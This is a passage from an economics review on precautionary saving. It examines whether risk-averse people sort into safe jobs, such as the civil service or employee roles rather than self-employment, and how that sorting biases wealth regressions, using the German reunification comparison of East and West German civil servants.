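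Findeisen could then calculate relative risk aversion for 1,435 men from their wealth and their answers to the survey's questions about risk, including a hypothetical lottery. More risk-averse men worked in occupations with less risk of both kinds, but for permanent risk the simple regression was significant only at the 10 percent level. One extra point of relative risk aversion was associated with a variance less than 1 percent below the average for both permanent and total risk. The weak link with permanent risk makes it harder to attribute a low estimate of precautionary saving to sorting, because households have the most reason to save against permanent risk.

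Riskier occupations in Findeisen's data also offered slightly lower wage growth, whereas Hartog's review found a premium. If the estimates are right, many men accept worse prospects for reasons unrelated to money, which weakens any link between jobs and attitudes to risk. Findeisen's model of career choice accordingly predicts that only about 3 percent of men would change occupation if they could insure against permanent changes in income.

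Some American evidence suggests that sorting is stronger when researchers measure each worker's own income risk. Sam Schulhofer-Wohl matched older Americans' survey answers to a question about risky jobs with their social security records. Pollmann and colleagues report that the more risk-tolerant group bore significantly more income risk, both from swings shared with the whole economy and from swings particular to the worker.

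### Starting a business

Becoming self-employed changes a person's income risk more than moving between two salaried occupations does. But comparing the self-employed with employees is a poor test of sorting, because a survey includes only those self-employed people whose businesses have survived. Caliendo, Fossen and Kritikos (2006), in *Risk Attitudes of Nascent Entrepreneurs*, therefore looked at people who were about to become self-employed. Of the 8,708 participants in the German household survey who were not self-employed when they answered questions about risk in 2004, 147 had become self-employed by 2005, or about 1.6 percent after weighting to match the population.

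Their main measure was a hypothetical lottery. Participants imagined winning €100,000 and said how much of it they would put into an investment that was equally likely to double or halve in value. Participants were given the odds in the lottery, whereas people who say they are willing to take risks in general may just be optimistic about the odds.

People who would invest €80,000 or more were 3.0 percentage points more likely to become self-employed than people who would invest nothing, a large difference given that the average was 1.6 percent. Those who would invest between €20,000 and €60,000 were no more likely to start a business than those who would invest nothing, and only about one employee in forty chose the highest amounts. Sorting into self-employment thus seems to come mainly from a small group of people who are very willing to take risks, and not to increase steadily with willingness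 to take risks.

A high score on the question about taking risks in one's career went with the largest increase in the probability of entry, 4.1 percentage points. But some participants were probably already planning a business when they answered, which would naturally make them report being willing to take career risks. A high score on the general question went with an increase of 1.8 percentage points. This is roughly in line with the later estimate by Hochmuth and colleagues, which implies that the probability of entry about doubles from the bottom to the top of the scale.

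People who are already self-employed describe themselves as much bolder than employees do, but the two groups make nearly the same choices when the odds are fixed. On the general risk question, 21 percent of the self-employed gave themselves a score of 8 or more, against 9 percent of employees. Their lottery answers, however, implied an average relative risk aversion of 2.88, against 2.83 for employees, and the difference was not significant. Part of the difference in self-descriptions may therefore reflect confidence in their own business, in which case a researcher who controls for the general question would be controlling for something other than risk aversion.

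Caliendo and colleagues also found that risk attitudes mattered only for people who left a regular job. For the 69 who had been unemployed or out of the labour force, none of the measures had a clear effect, apart from a marginal one for the career question. This makes sense, since self-employment may be no riskier than continued unemployment, but 69 people are too few to show that attitudes do not matter. The estimated effect for the lottery question in this group was 4.9 percentage points, larger than the 2.3 points for employees, but too imprecise to be statistically significant.

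If the difference is real, the bias in studies of saving among the self-employed would be smaller than the effect for former employees suggests. Nearly half of the new self-employed came from outside employment, and if comfort with risk was not why they became self-employed, they would save against that risk like anyone else.

### Public employees

A tenured public post is the usual example of a stable job, so researchers have often asked whether public employees are more risk-averse than others. Chang (2023), in *Risk aversion and public sector employment*, studied 6,276 South Korean employees between 2000 and 2017. Chang measured risk aversion by the share of a person's total assets held in real estate, which was treated as the safe asset because Korean property prices had fluctuated far less than share or bond prices over the period.

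People who began their careers in the public sector held about 68 percent of their assets in property when they started, compared with 63 percent for those who began in the private sector. Public employees were also less likely to own shares. The gap did not widen or narrow as people spent more years in their jobs. Chang concluded that public employees are more risk averse mainly because cautious people choose the public sector, and that working there helps sustain their caution.

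The first half of that conclusion has reasonable support, since the difference was there at the start. However, Chang could not observe help from parents, and a family that can pay for a flat may also be able to support a child preparing for a civil-service exam. Property is also an imperfect sign of caution, because the alternative includes bank deposits, which are low-risk. On the other hand, a secure salary should make it easier to take risks with savings, so the greater caution of public employees is more notable than a gap of five percentage points suggests.

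The claim that the sector sustains risk aversion is much weaker. Chang infers it from the constant gap, but the gap would also stay constant if attitudes never changed and the sector had no influence. People who left the public sector provide a better test, because they should have moved towards riskier assets if the sector had kept them cautious. However, the 697 who left for private jobs still held somewhat more property than others, a result significant only at the 10 percent level.

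It is also not certain that the gap is constant. The estimate of its yearly change is accurate to about 0.2 percentage points, which over a twenty-year career adds up to nearly the size of the gap itself. A moderate effect of the job could therefore have gone undetected.

Other studies also find, with some exceptions, that cautious people tend to prefer the public sector. *The Gender Wage Gap and Sample Selection via Risk Attitudes* (Jung, 2014) found that Korean women are more risk averse than men and therefore prefer public jobs. Because these jobs generally pay less, this preference explains part of the gender wage gap. *Risk aversion and the teaching profession* (Ayaita and Stürmer, 2020) used twelve waves of a representative German data set and found that teachers were more risk averse than even other civil servants, particularly about their careers.

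Chang's review of earlier work also lists null results. Barry Bozeman and Gordon Kingsley found little difference between public and private managers in 1998, and in experiments published in 2019 by Sean Nicholson-Crotty and colleagues, public managers were no more risk averse than private ones. Managers may be unusual among public employees, but these results suggest that the sector people work in is only a rough substitute for a measure of their attitudes to risk.

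### Which comes first, the job or the attitude?

Most of these comparisons measure attitudes years after people chose their jobs, so the job may have shaped the attitude. The best check is to ask people before they start work. Didier Fouarge, Ben Kriechel and Thomas Dohmen surveyed Dutch school leavers and graduates around the time they entered the labour market, and matched the answers to administrative wage data. According to Pollmann and colleagues, the study found that more risk-tolerant people entered occupations with more unexplained variation in pay. The link was therefore probably missing among the least experienced Germans because the sample was too small. *Adolescents' attitudes to risk and their employment sector choices in adulthood* relates the risks people took as teenagers to the sector they later worked in.

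Both attitudes and family wealth sort people before their first job. Raven Saks and Stephen Shore found that American students with wealthier parents more often chose subjects leading to occupations with uncertain pay, so the bias from family wealth can arise among employees as well as business owners.

Lee, Wang and Tai (2026), in *Individual Risk Aversion and Public Sector Socialization*, used the German household survey from 2008 to 2018 to test whether public sector work changes people's risk aversion. After accounting for total years of work, they found no separate effect of years in the public sector. One of their models suggested a small, gradual rise in risk aversion among long-serving public employees, but comparisons of the same person at different dates showed stable attitudes. Ayaita and Stürmer likewise found no sign that teaching makes people more cautious. For public employees,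 then, the German and Korean evidence points to selection, so risk attitudes measured mid-career should be a fair guide to attitudes at entry.

The evidence on the self-employed conflicts. In *Individual Differences in Risk Preference*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied twelve life events, including marriage and becoming self-employed, among 14,558 participants in the German survey. They matched people who went through an event with similar people who did not, so that pre-existing differences would not look like effects of the event. Risk attitudes predicted who would experience many of the events, but did not change significantly after most events.

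The earlier study of entry into self-employment used the same survey and found that people became substantially more willing to take risks after starting a business. The two results are compatible if self-employment is one of the exceptions among the twelve events. They may also differ because people who are already becoming more willing to take risks are more likely to start a business, and without well-matched controls, that trend would look like an effect of starting one.

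Attitudes also change for other reasons. The correlation between answers to the German risk question in 2004 and 2006 was 0.50, compared with about 0.6 over six weeks. If the six-week correlation is below 1 only because of noise, the underlying attitudes had a correlation of about 0.8 across the two years, so they were fairly stable but not fixed. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk-Taking Propensity Changes, Especially in Young Adulthood and in Older Age*, willingness to take risks changes most at the two ends of adult life. Young adulthood is also when most people settle into an occupation, so attitudes and jobs may change together without either causing the other. Claudia Sahm found that neither job displacement nor a fall in income or wealth changed people's willingness to take risks.

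Bonin and colleagues found one result that is hard to explain by sorting at the start of a career. They looked separately at men who had lived in East Germany before 1989, where the state restricted the choice of occupation. Many of these men would have had little say in their first jobs, which is why Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln could use East Germans to study saving without self-selection. If people sorted only when they first chose a job, the link between risk attitudes and occupational risk should be weaker among these men than among West Germans. In the 2004 data it was at least as strong. We can't tell from that survey whether enough of them had moved to jobs that suited them better in the fifteen years after the Wall fell, or whether their jobs had gradually changed how they felt about risk.

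## Regressions of household wealth on income risk

Regressions of household wealth on income risk give estimates of the share of wealth due to precautionary saving that range from almost zero to as much as half. Sorting by risk attitude may explain part of this range, but differences in how researchers measure income risk and treat business owners probably explain more.

### The standard regression

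Carroll and Samwick (1995), in *How Important is Precautionary Saving?*, derived an equation linking income risk to the target level of wealth that prudent, impatient households aim for. A typical version is

log(wealth) = a₀ + a₁ × (income risk) + a₂ × log(permanent income) + (effects of age, family and region) + error

The coefficient a₁ measures how much more wealth households hold when their income is riskier, among households with the same permanent income and similar circumstances. The equation includes age and family because people also save for retirement and for their children. If a₂ equals 1, the regression is equivalent to regressing the ratio of wealth to permanent income on the other variables.

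Researchers then convert a₁ into a share of total wealth by calculating what households would own if all faced as little income risk as the safest ones. Suppose a₁ is 2.5, the variance of a household's log income is 0.05, and the variance for the safest households is 0.01. The household's log wealth would fall by 2.5 × 0.04 = 0.1, so wealth of €20,000 would fall to about €18,100. The precautionary share is the sum of these reductions in wealth over all households, divided by their total wealth.

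This share excludes what the safest households have saved against the risk they face. If everyone had the same very risky income, the share would be zero. Calculating it also requires assuming that people in risky jobs would respond to a change in risk as the differences between households suggest, which may be wrong if they chose their jobs.

### How researchers measure income risk

The simplest measure of income risk is a person's occupation. Skinner's *Risky Income, Life Cycle Consumption, and Precautionary Savings* used it and found that the self-employed and salespeople saved less than other workers despite their unusually uncertain incomes. This contradicted the paper's model, and Skinner thought lower risk aversion might partly explain it.

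Skinner's result has other possible explanations. He looked at yearly saving, which may be low for a salesperson who has already reached a target level of wealth. The self-employed may also understate their income to interviewers, which would make their saving look lower than it is. Lusardi (1997), in *Precautionary Saving and Subjective Earnings Variance*, argued that occupation may be a bad proxy for income risk, because people in the same occupation can face quite different risks.

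Many later studies therefore measure how much each household's own income has varied. They follow a household for several years, remove the income growth predicted by its age, education and occupation, and calculate the variance of the rest. But some of this variation is not risk. A parent who plans to work part-time for a year, and does, will seem to have an unstable income. Fagereng, Guiso and Pistaferri (2017), in *Firm-Related Risk and Precautionary Saving Response*, showed that this biases the estimated response to risk towards zero, because the variance includes planned changes, which households don't save against as they would against risk.

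The usual remedy for noisy measures of household risk is instrumental variables. The researcher predicts each household's risk from its occupation, education and industry, and uses only the predicted part in the wealth regression. This averages out much of the noise in individual histories, but it is valid only if occupation affects wealth solely through risk and permanent income. That condition fails if cautious people choose the civil service, because the estimates again rely on comparing occupations that people chose.

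Researchers can also measure income risk by asking people what they expect. Mastrogiacomo and Alessie (2010), in *The Precautionary Saving Motive and Wealth Accumulation*, used a Dutch survey that asked how likely household income was to rise or fall by various percentages over the next twelve months. They converted the answers into probabilities and calculated a variance for each person. Such answers can reflect what people know about their own prospects, which researchers would otherwise have to guess.

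However, the answers cover only one year, and the largest losses are hard to record. Mastrogiacomo and Alessie counted any expected fall of more than 15 percent as a fall of exactly 15 percent. If someone has a 5 percent chance of losing 40 percent of their income and no other uncertainty, the true variance is 0.0076, but the recorded variance would be about 0.0011, one seventh as large. Since prudent people save especially against rare, large losses, this cap could hide much of the risk that matters most to them.

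### Low estimates

*Earnings Uncertainty and Precautionary Saving* (Guiso, Jappelli and Terlizzese, 1992) measures earnings uncertainty from the expectations that Italian households reported in 1989. Households with more uncertain earnings held more wealth, as the theory predicts, but uncertainty explained only about 2 percent of total wealth.

Lusardi confirmed this figure with an ordinary regression on the same Italian survey, but found 20 to 24 percent with instrumental variables. If the tenfold difference came entirely from noise in people's answers, only about a tenth of the variation in those answers would reflect differences in the risk they faced. That is possible for a question about a single year, though the instruments may also pick up other differences between households.

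Mastrogiacomo and Alessie proposed another reason for the low Italian estimate. Guiso and colleagues used only the household head's answers, although a second earner's income is typically less secure. When Mastrogiacomo and Alessie added the second earner's uncertainty to their Dutch regressions, the precautionary share rose to about 30 percent, close to their estimate from past variation in income. A household's risk depends on both jobs, so a shopkeeper married to a tenured teacher, for example, has less reason to save than a shopkeeper who lives alone.

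Dynan (1993), in *How Prudent Are Consumers?*, avoided wealth altogether and studied how household spending grows. A prudent household facing risk spends less now and more later, so its spending should grow faster. With constant relative risk aversion,

average spending growth = ½ × (relative prudence) × (variance of spending growth) + other influences

Researchers don't observe the variance that households expect, so Dynan used squared changes in their spending and predicted them from characteristics such as education and occupation. The resulting estimate of prudence was fairly precise, but Dynan concluded that it was too small to be consistent with widely accepted beliefs about risk aversion.

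Sorting could produce such a result. Suppose that cautious households have a relative prudence of 4 and a variance of 0.01, while bold households have a relative prudence of 2 and a variance of 0.02. If nothing else affects growth, spending grows by 2 percent a year in both groups. A researcher would find no link between risk and growth, and would therefore estimate a prudence of zero when the average is 3.

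Dynan reported some evidence that self-selection does not explain the low estimate. The weak sorting among German employees also suggests this, since an error of about 8 percent could not turn a true prudence of 3 into an estimate close to zero.

Problems with the method are a better explanation of the low estimate. Fagereng and colleagues point out that education and occupation either predict the variance poorly or also predict how people planned their spending. For instance, a young doctor's spending will probably rise quickly because of expected promotions, whatever the risk. *The Degree of Precautionary Saving* extended Dynan's method and attributed a significant part of the low estimate to omitted-variable bias. It also found much higher prudence among households that have trouble borrowing, although Dynan had concluded that such households did not seem to explain the low estimate.

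Fagereng and colleagues instead used shocks to employers as the source of risk. They matched Norwegian workers to their firms in administrative records and measured the unpredictable variation in each firm's output. Firms pass on to wages about 7 percent of a lasting shock and 2 percent of a temporary one. Using these shocks to predict the variance of spending, they estimated a relative prudence of about 2, the value implied by logarithmic utility. They also estimated that about two thirds of earnings risk ends up as unwanted changes in spending, while households insure the rest.

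Workers can't control what happens to their firm, so this removes changes in income that they chose. But they do choose their employer, and if cautious people avoid volatile firms, sorting would still bias the estimate of 2 downward. The study also covers only employees of private firms, so it cannot show how much public employees would save if they faced the same risk.

### High estimates and business owners

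Carroll and Samwick used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families since 1968, to estimate how wealth varied with income risk. They calculated that 39 to 46 percent of the wealth in their sample existed because some households faced more risk than the safest group. In the version published in 1998, the range was 32 to 50 percent. Bartzsch's review also lists a British study by Valentino Dardanoni, who measured risk by the spread of pay within occupations and attributed more than 60 percent of saving to precaution.

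These numbers are hard to reconcile with the Italian 2 percent. American households can rely less on the state than Italian ones, but another paper by Carroll and Samwick suggests a different reason for the gap. *The Nature of Precautionary Wealth* (1997) also found more wealth among households with less certain incomes. According to Bartzsch, however, the estimated effect of risk shrank substantially and became statistically insignificant once Carroll and Samwick controlled for occupation, mainly because of farmers and the self-employed.

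*The Importance of Business Owners in Assessing the Size of Precautionary Savings* (Hurst, Lusardi and colleagues, 2010) examines this using the same American panel. Business owners have riskier incomes than employees and hold far more wealth, but they hold much of it for reasons other than precaution. Analysing owners and other households separately, the paper estimates that precautionary saving against earnings risk makes up less than 10 percent of wealth within each group. It concludes that earlier studies found large effects because they pooled the two groups.

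A simple example shows how pooling does this. Suppose all households have the same permanent income. Nine in ten are employees, with an income variance of 0.02 and wealth equal to one year's income. The tenth owns a business and has an income variance of 0.10 and wealth equal to four years' income, because the business needs equipment and stock. No household has saved because of risk. But a regression on all the households would show wealth rising with risk, and would imply that reducing everyone's variance to 0.02 would lower each owner's wealth by three years' income. Averaged over all households, that is a reduction of 0.3 years' income from a mean of 1.3, so the researcher would conclude that 23 percent of all wealth is precautionary when none of it is.

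Sorting on risk aversion biases the same comparison in the opposite direction. Suppose the average employee would save an extra 0.8 years' income if exposed to an owner's risk, but owners are less risk-averse and have saved only an extra 0.2. With business capital worth 3 years' income, their total wealth exceeds an employee's by 3.2 years' income. Attributing all of this to risk would overstate the average employee's response fourfold, while subtracting the business capital would leave only 0.2 and understate the response by three quarters. If the business capital were worth 0.6 years' income, the two errors would happen to cancel and the pooled regression would give the right answer.

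This also helps to explain why Skinner reached the opposite conclusion about risk from Carroll and Samwick. Skinner measured saving out of income, which leaves out growth in the value of a business. Self-employed people could save less than others by this measure and still be richer.

Separating owners from employees removes the distortion from business capital, but it also removes the clearest case of sorting. Self-selection is therefore unlikely to bias the low estimate for employees by a very large amount. If sorting among American employees is as weak as in the German surveys, correcting for it would raise an estimate of 10 percent to about 11 percent. Other sources of error, such as noisy measures of income risk, could still have larger effects.

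### Adding a measure of risk aversion

Bartzsch's German study tests the effect of sorting more directly, since it gives estimates with and without a control for risk aversion. It excludes the self-employed, so business capital can't have inflated the results. Its main measure, net financial wealth, is savings, securities and private insurance policies minus debts other than housing loans.

Bartzsch tried five measures of income risk. Each regression used occupation, education and industry as instruments and covered 1,472 households.

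| Measure of income risk | Precautionary share with risk aversion controlled | Share without the control |
|---|---|---|
| Squared change in income, 1998 to 2002 | 20.8% | 22.1% |
| Variance of income | 26.7% | 28.3% |
| Variance of log income | 14.6% | 16.0% |
| Logarithm of the variance of income | 20.6% | 22.2% |
| Logarithm of the variance of log income | 20.4% | 22.7% |
| Average | 20.6% | 22.3% |

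Adding the control lowers every estimate by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points instead of raising it. But the choice of risk measure matters far more than the control, since the shares in the middle column differ by as much as 12 points across measures.

The estimates are also imprecise. The effect of risk was significant at the 5 percent level for two of the five measures, at the 10 percent level for a third, and insignificant for the other two. When Bartzsch added risk aversion, the coefficient on the squared change in income fell from 6.2 to 5.8, with standard errors of about 2.5. Both regressions use the same households, so we can trust the direction of the change more than the size of either estimate.

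In Bartzsch's regressions, each extra point of financial risk aversion, on a scale from 0 to 10, was associated with about 5 percent less financial wealth. A household one standard deviation (2.3 points) more risk averse therefore held about 12 percent less, perhaps only because cautious investments earn lower returns. Controlling for risk aversion barely changes the estimated effect of income risk because the instruments compare groups of workers, and average attitudes differ little between occupations.

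The result depends heavily on what counts as wealth. When Bartzsch added the value of housing, minus mortgages, households with riskier incomes held less wealth than others, and the "precautionary share" became −23 percent on average with the control and −22 percent without it. Bartzsch attributes this to German homes being hard to sell quickly, which makes them a poor reserve. Job choice may also contribute, since people with steady pay can commit to a mortgage more easily and those who want a house may look for a steady job. Carroll and Samwick, by contrast, found a positive effect of risk even on total wealth in the United States, where owners can borrow against their homes more easily.

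The logarithm of wealth is also undefined for zero or negative amounts. Bartzsch therefore had to leave out nearly half of the households in the full German survey, because they reported no positive net financial wealth. Some of them presumably had risky incomes and no reserve, which is evidence against strong precautionary saving, so the 20 percent may apply only to people who save.

### What the regressions can and cannot separate

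Regressions can distinguish precautionary saving from business capital when researchers study business owners and employees separately. They can also show whether an estimate holds with a different measure of risk or wealth, and many estimates don't. They are much less useful for telling weak prudence from self-selection into jobs.

Asking people directly about their savings does not fully solve this problem. *Disentangling the Importance of the Precautionary Saving Motive* (Kennickell and Lusardi, 2004) used an American survey question about how much people wanted to hold for emergencies. The answers came to about 8 percent of total wealth, and the motive was particularly important for older households and business owners. *The surprisingly low importance of income uncertainty for precaution* used a similar question and found that households rarely mention unemployment as a reason to save,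 and that those who feel less certain about their income do not hold more liquid savings.

These answers do not rely on comparing occupations, so they are good evidence that most Americans hold little wealth specifically to protect against income risk. But people report how much they need in their current jobs. The cautious civil servant from the first example would truthfully report needing almost nothing, even though the same person would save €3,100 as a trader.

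Controlling for risk aversion helps only if the survey measures it well, and the German survey answers are noisy. A researcher could learn more by comparing two groups of people in the same secure jobs, one that chose them for their security and one that did not. If sorting matters, the wealth gap between workers in secure and insecure jobs should be smaller where people chose their jobs freely.

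## The German reunification study of assigned and chosen jobs

German reunification in 1990 made such a comparison possible. West German civil servants had applied for their posts knowing how secure they were. East German civil servants had entered theirs under a communist government that steered careers largely for political reasons and guaranteed everyone a job. Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln compared each group's wealth with that of other workers from the same part of the country. They were the first to use reunification as a natural experiment, an outside event that changes people's circumstances in a way they did not choose.

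### Job security before and after 1990

The German state appoints its civil servants, known as *Beamte*, for life, usually after a probationary period, and can remove them only for serious misconduct. They include police officers, public prosecutors, tax officials and many teachers, but nurses in public hospitals normally have ordinary employment contracts. Young West Germans who disliked risk had a good reason to seek a civil-service post, since almost every other job carried some risk of unemployment.

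Workers in the German Democratic Republic (GDR), the communist state that governed East Germany until 1990, did not have this reason. Böhm and Riedel point out in *On selection into public civil service* that GDR workers had an employment guarantee whatever their occupation. Findeisen reports that Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln found that income risk seemed to be absent there. The planned economy also allowed almost no private business, so few people could choose the riskiest kind of job.

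The GDR also restricted people's choice of occupation. Findeisen therefore left East Germans out of the study of occupational risk, and describes their careers as largely determined by politics. For example, political involvement counted alongside grades in university admissions, so it influenced who could enter professions that required a degree.

Sorting by attitude to risk should therefore be weak in the East, because people had limited choice and every job was about equally safe. The second reason holds even if many East Germans got the job they wanted. Someone who became a teacher instead of an engineer in 1975 may have liked children or disliked factories, but was not exchanging a risky income for a safe one.

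The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, and the two states merged in October 1990. He, Huang and colleagues (2014) explain in *Breaking the “Iron Rice Bowl” and Precautionary Savings* that most eastern civil servants kept their jobs, while income risk rose considerably for other workers in the East. The teacher and the engineer, whose jobs had been equally safe in 1989, now faced very different prospects. Neither could have considered this when choosing a career, because hardly anyone expected the GDR to disappear.

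### Comparing the two wealth gaps

In the West, the wealth gap between civil servants and other workers reflects both income risk and self-selection. In the East, it should reflect only income risk, so subtracting the western gap from the eastern one should leave the effect of self-selection. This is a difference-in-differences comparison in which the second difference is between two populations rather than two dates.

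In the earlier two-job example, western workers choose their jobs freely and save €500 in either one, so the western gap is zero. Eastern workers are like those with randomly assigned jobs, who save €312.50 in the stable job and €1,250 in the risky one. The eastern gap is €937.50, and a researcher who studied only the West would miss all of it.

The same comparison can be written as a regression:

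saving = b₀ + b₁ × (risky job) + b₂ × (from the East) + b₃ × (risky job and from the East)

Each variable in brackets equals 1 if the description fits the worker and 0 otherwise. The western gap is b₁, the eastern gap is b₁ + b₃, and b₃ measures self-selection. In the example, b₁ is zero and b₃ is €937.50. The coefficient b₂ is −€187.50 because the eastern civil service includes bold people who would not have applied for such a post in the West and who save very little once they have one. A researcher would also control for age, family and permanent income. But the regression doesn't need a measure of risk aversion, which is a great advantage because the survey answers are so noisy.

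Permanent income is hard to measure for East Germans because their pay changed so fast. Household income in the East, including transfers, rose from around 35 percent of the western level in the spring of 1990 to about 80 percent in 1994. An average of several years' pay would therefore be far below the income an eastern household could expect later. In a study of job security in China that built on the German study, He and colleagues describe a measure similar to the one Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln used. They divided each household head's earnings by average earnings in the same year, averaged this ratio over several years, and then applied it to income in the year of the survey. A pay rise that everyone receives cancels out in the first step. A teacher who earned 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 times the average in three successive years would count as earning 10 percent more than average in the long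 run, even if the teacher's pay had doubled over that time.

Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln concluded that risk-averse people's self-selection into low-risk jobs is economically important. In this design, that means the extra wealth of people in riskier jobs was larger among those from the East, who had not chosen their jobs for security, than among those from the West. In an earlier working paper, they warned that ignoring self-selection could lead to a "false rejection of the theory" of precautionary saving, while in the published version they warned of systematic underestimation of such saving. Either can happen, depending on how completely workers sort, as the two-job example showed.

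The conclusion suggests much stronger sorting than the surveys of German employees did. Both can be right, because the difference between an ordinary contract and tenure is larger than the difference between two salaried occupations. Findeisen also points out that Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln divide workers only into public and private groups, although income risk varies widely between occupations. Their estimate therefore can't be used to correct a regression that compares, say, salespeople with machine operators.

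### What could distort the comparison

The subtraction is valid only if the eastern gap equals what the western gap would have been if westerners had not chosen their jobs. The next table uses the same two-job example to show how the eastern gap changes when this condition fails in different ways. The western gap stays at zero throughout, so the last column is also the researcher's estimate of self-selection.

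| What is different in the East | Saving of civil servants | Saving of other workers | Eastern gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing except job assignment | €312.50 | €1,250 | €937.50 |
| Cautious people fill 60% of civil-service posts and 40% of other jobs | €350 | €1,100 | €750 |
| Civil servants fear for their posts (income variance of 50, not 25) | €625 | €1,250 | €625 |
| Everyone has had time to save only half of what they want | €156.25 | €625 | €468.75 |
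| Other jobs are riskier than in the West (variance of 125, not 100) | €312.50 | €1,562.50 | €1,250 |
| Everyone is a fifth more risk averse than in the West | €375 | €1,500 | €1,125 |

Sorting in the East, job insecurity among civil servants and slow saving would lead to an underestimate of self-selection, while riskier jobs or more cautious people in the East would lead to an overestimate. The first three problems are less worrying because Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln found a substantial effect despite them.

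Business owners also complicate the comparison. If the western sample includes them, their business capital raises the western gap for reasons unrelated to risk. The GDR had very few business owners, so the two gaps would no longer be comparable. A researcher has to leave them out or treat them separately, as in the American wealth regressions.

### Political selection, job changes and migration

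The GDR did not assign careers at random. If it favoured loyal citizens for state posts, and people who conform tend to be cautious, then cautious people were overrepresented in the eastern civil service too, and the study would have understated self-selection. If the posts went mainly to ambitious people who were willing to take risks, the eastern gap would be too large and the study would have overstated self-selection. It isn't clear which is more likely. Berlemann and Luik (2026), in *Institutional Reform and Depositors’ Portfolio Choice*, describe a school system that suppressed diverging opinions and left little room for initiative, which suggests that the GDR rewarded conformity. But conformity would have helped people into any good career, including engineering or management, and not just into the jobs that became secure after 1990.

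East Germans could also choose new jobs after the GDR ended. Liepmann and Müller note in *A Proposed Data Set for Analyzing the Labor Market Trajectories* that by 1992 significant fractions of them had already lost their jobs, changed their occupation or industry, or moved to the West. When a cautious engineer takes a secure post or a bold official leaves one, the eastern civil service becomes more like the western one and the eastern gap narrows. The 2004 survey data are consistent with this, since the link between risk attitudes and occupational risk was by then at least as strong among men from the East as among men from the West.

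The comparison is therefore most informative soon after 1990, when few people had moved to jobs that suited their risk preferences, but by then they had also had little time to save. Restricting the sample to people who stayed in their pre-1990 occupation would reduce this self-selection, but engineers who still had their old job in the mid-1990s probably worked for the more successful firms, so they faced less risk than the average engineer had in 1990.

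Migration is less of a problem in this household survey because it tracks people by origin. Fuchs-Schündeln (2008), in *The Response of Household Saving to the Large Shock of German Reunification*, explains that the survey's eastern sample began in the summer of 1990 and covered the territory of the GDR. Households in that sample still count as East German if they later move to Munich. Two other large German surveys record only where a household currently lives, so researchers using them would wrongly count such a household as western.

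The survey's eastern sample misses everyone who left between the fall of the Wall and the summer of 1990, who were probably bolder than those who stayed. If they came mainly from outside the civil service, the remaining workers in riskier jobs would be unusually cautious and the eastern gap would be too large.

### Little wealth and little time to build more

East Germans entered the new economy with far less wealth than West Germans of the same age, and the difference was greatest for older households. The currency conversion of July 1990 further reduced larger savings. A person aged between 15 and 60 could exchange 4,000 East German marks into Deutsche Marks at 1:1 and the rest at 2:1. Someone with 4,000 marks therefore received 4,000 Deutsche Marks, while someone with 20,000 received 12,000, which reduced the ratio between their savings from five to three.

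Fuchs-Schündeln argues that the East–West difference in starting wealth can be treated as exogenous (unrelated to people's preferences) because East Germans had lived under a different economic regime for up to 45 years. For comparing civil servants with other workers, however, it matters more whether the two groups within the East started out equally poor. East Germans can't have saved much against income risk in GDR times, since there was little of it. But officials may have earned more than engineers, or spent more because they could get scarce goods more easily. The currency conversion narrowed any differences in savings but didn't remove them.

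Fuchs-Schündeln's own paper is about how quickly East Germans built up wealth after 1990. It follows working-age households in the German survey from 1992 to 2000, with 14,874 yearly observations from the West and 9,085 from the East. The saving rate is the share of disposable income that a household puts aside in a usual month, plus its mortgage repayments. West Germans saved about 12 percent throughout, while the East German rate fell from almost 15 percent in 1992 to around 11.5 percent in 2000.

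The gap in saving rates between East and West Germans was larger for older people. In 1992 East Germans under 30 saved 1.7 percentage points more of their income than West Germans of the same age. The difference was about 2.5 points for those between 30 and 40, and about 4.5 points for those over 40. The gap then shrank by an average of 0.57 points a year. The age pattern is less certain than the decline, because the confidence intervals for the age groups overlap.

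Fuchs-Schündeln built a model of saving over a lifetime to explain these patterns. Households in the model save for retirement, face uncertain pay, cannot borrow freely and change in size as children arrive and leave. They begin the 1990s with the actual wealth of East or West Germans their age. The model matched the saving rates closely, but it could reproduce the convergence between East and West only with a precautionary motive. Households that need a reserve save a lot until they have one and then save less, as East Germans did. Changes in family size alone would have raised the saving rates of younger East Germans over the decade.

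Income growth doesn't explain the decline in eastern saving either, at least for households that plan ahead. East German incomes were still catching up quickly in 1992 and had stalled at around 85 percent of the western level by 1996. People who expect a pay rise have a reason to spend more now, so eastern saving should have started low and risen. Habit could explain why it started high and fell, if people were slow to raise their spending as their incomes grew. Fuchs-Schündeln mentions habit as a general explanation for high saving during fast growth, but notes that it can't easily explain why spending usually falls later in life.

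*The Response of Household Saving* gives good evidence that income risk influenced the saving of people who had not chosen to be exposed to it, but it provides little evidence about sorting because it doesn't compare occupations. An earlier article by Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln, *The Savings Behavior of East and West Germans*, also found that the differences between age groups fit the theory of lifetime saving.

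The saving rates also give a rough idea of how much time the comparison of civil servants needs. If the eastern rate fell steadily from 15 to 11.5 percent, an average household saved somewhat more than one year's income between 1992 and 2000, before any withdrawals. By the end of 1993 it would have saved only about 0.3 years' income. In the first few years, East Germans would thus still have been well short of the wealth they were aiming for, so a comparison based on those years would probably understate the effect of self-selection.

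### Riskier jobs in the East

Eastern firms had to adapt to a market economy within a few years, and an engineer in Leipzig was probably in more danger of losing a job than one in Stuttgart. Part of the larger eastern gap would then reflect greater risk rather than self-selection. In the table, raising the variance of the other eastern jobs from 100 to 125 increases the gap by a third.

Dividing each gap by the difference in risk that produced it solves this problem. With a variance of 125, the eastern gap is €1,250 and the difference in variance is 100, so saving rises by €12.50 for each unit of variance. With a variance of 100, the gap is €937.50 and the difference is 75, which again gives €12.50. But this requires a good measure of income risk in both parts of the country. Past incomes are a poor measure of risk for people whose economy has just changed, because incomes had almost no risk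 before 1990 and went through large planned and expected changes in the years just after.

The risk of unemployment also lowers expected income. An eastern engineer would therefore have saved more than a teacher even without any prudence, and the difference-in-differences removes this extra saving only if western engineers were equally pessimistic about their income. Pensions raise a similar problem, because German civil servants have a more generous scheme than the ordinary one and so need less wealth for old age. The difference-in-differences removes this effect if the scheme was worth as much to eastern civil servants as to western ones, but the eastern ones joined it late in their careers.

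### Attitudes formed in the GDR

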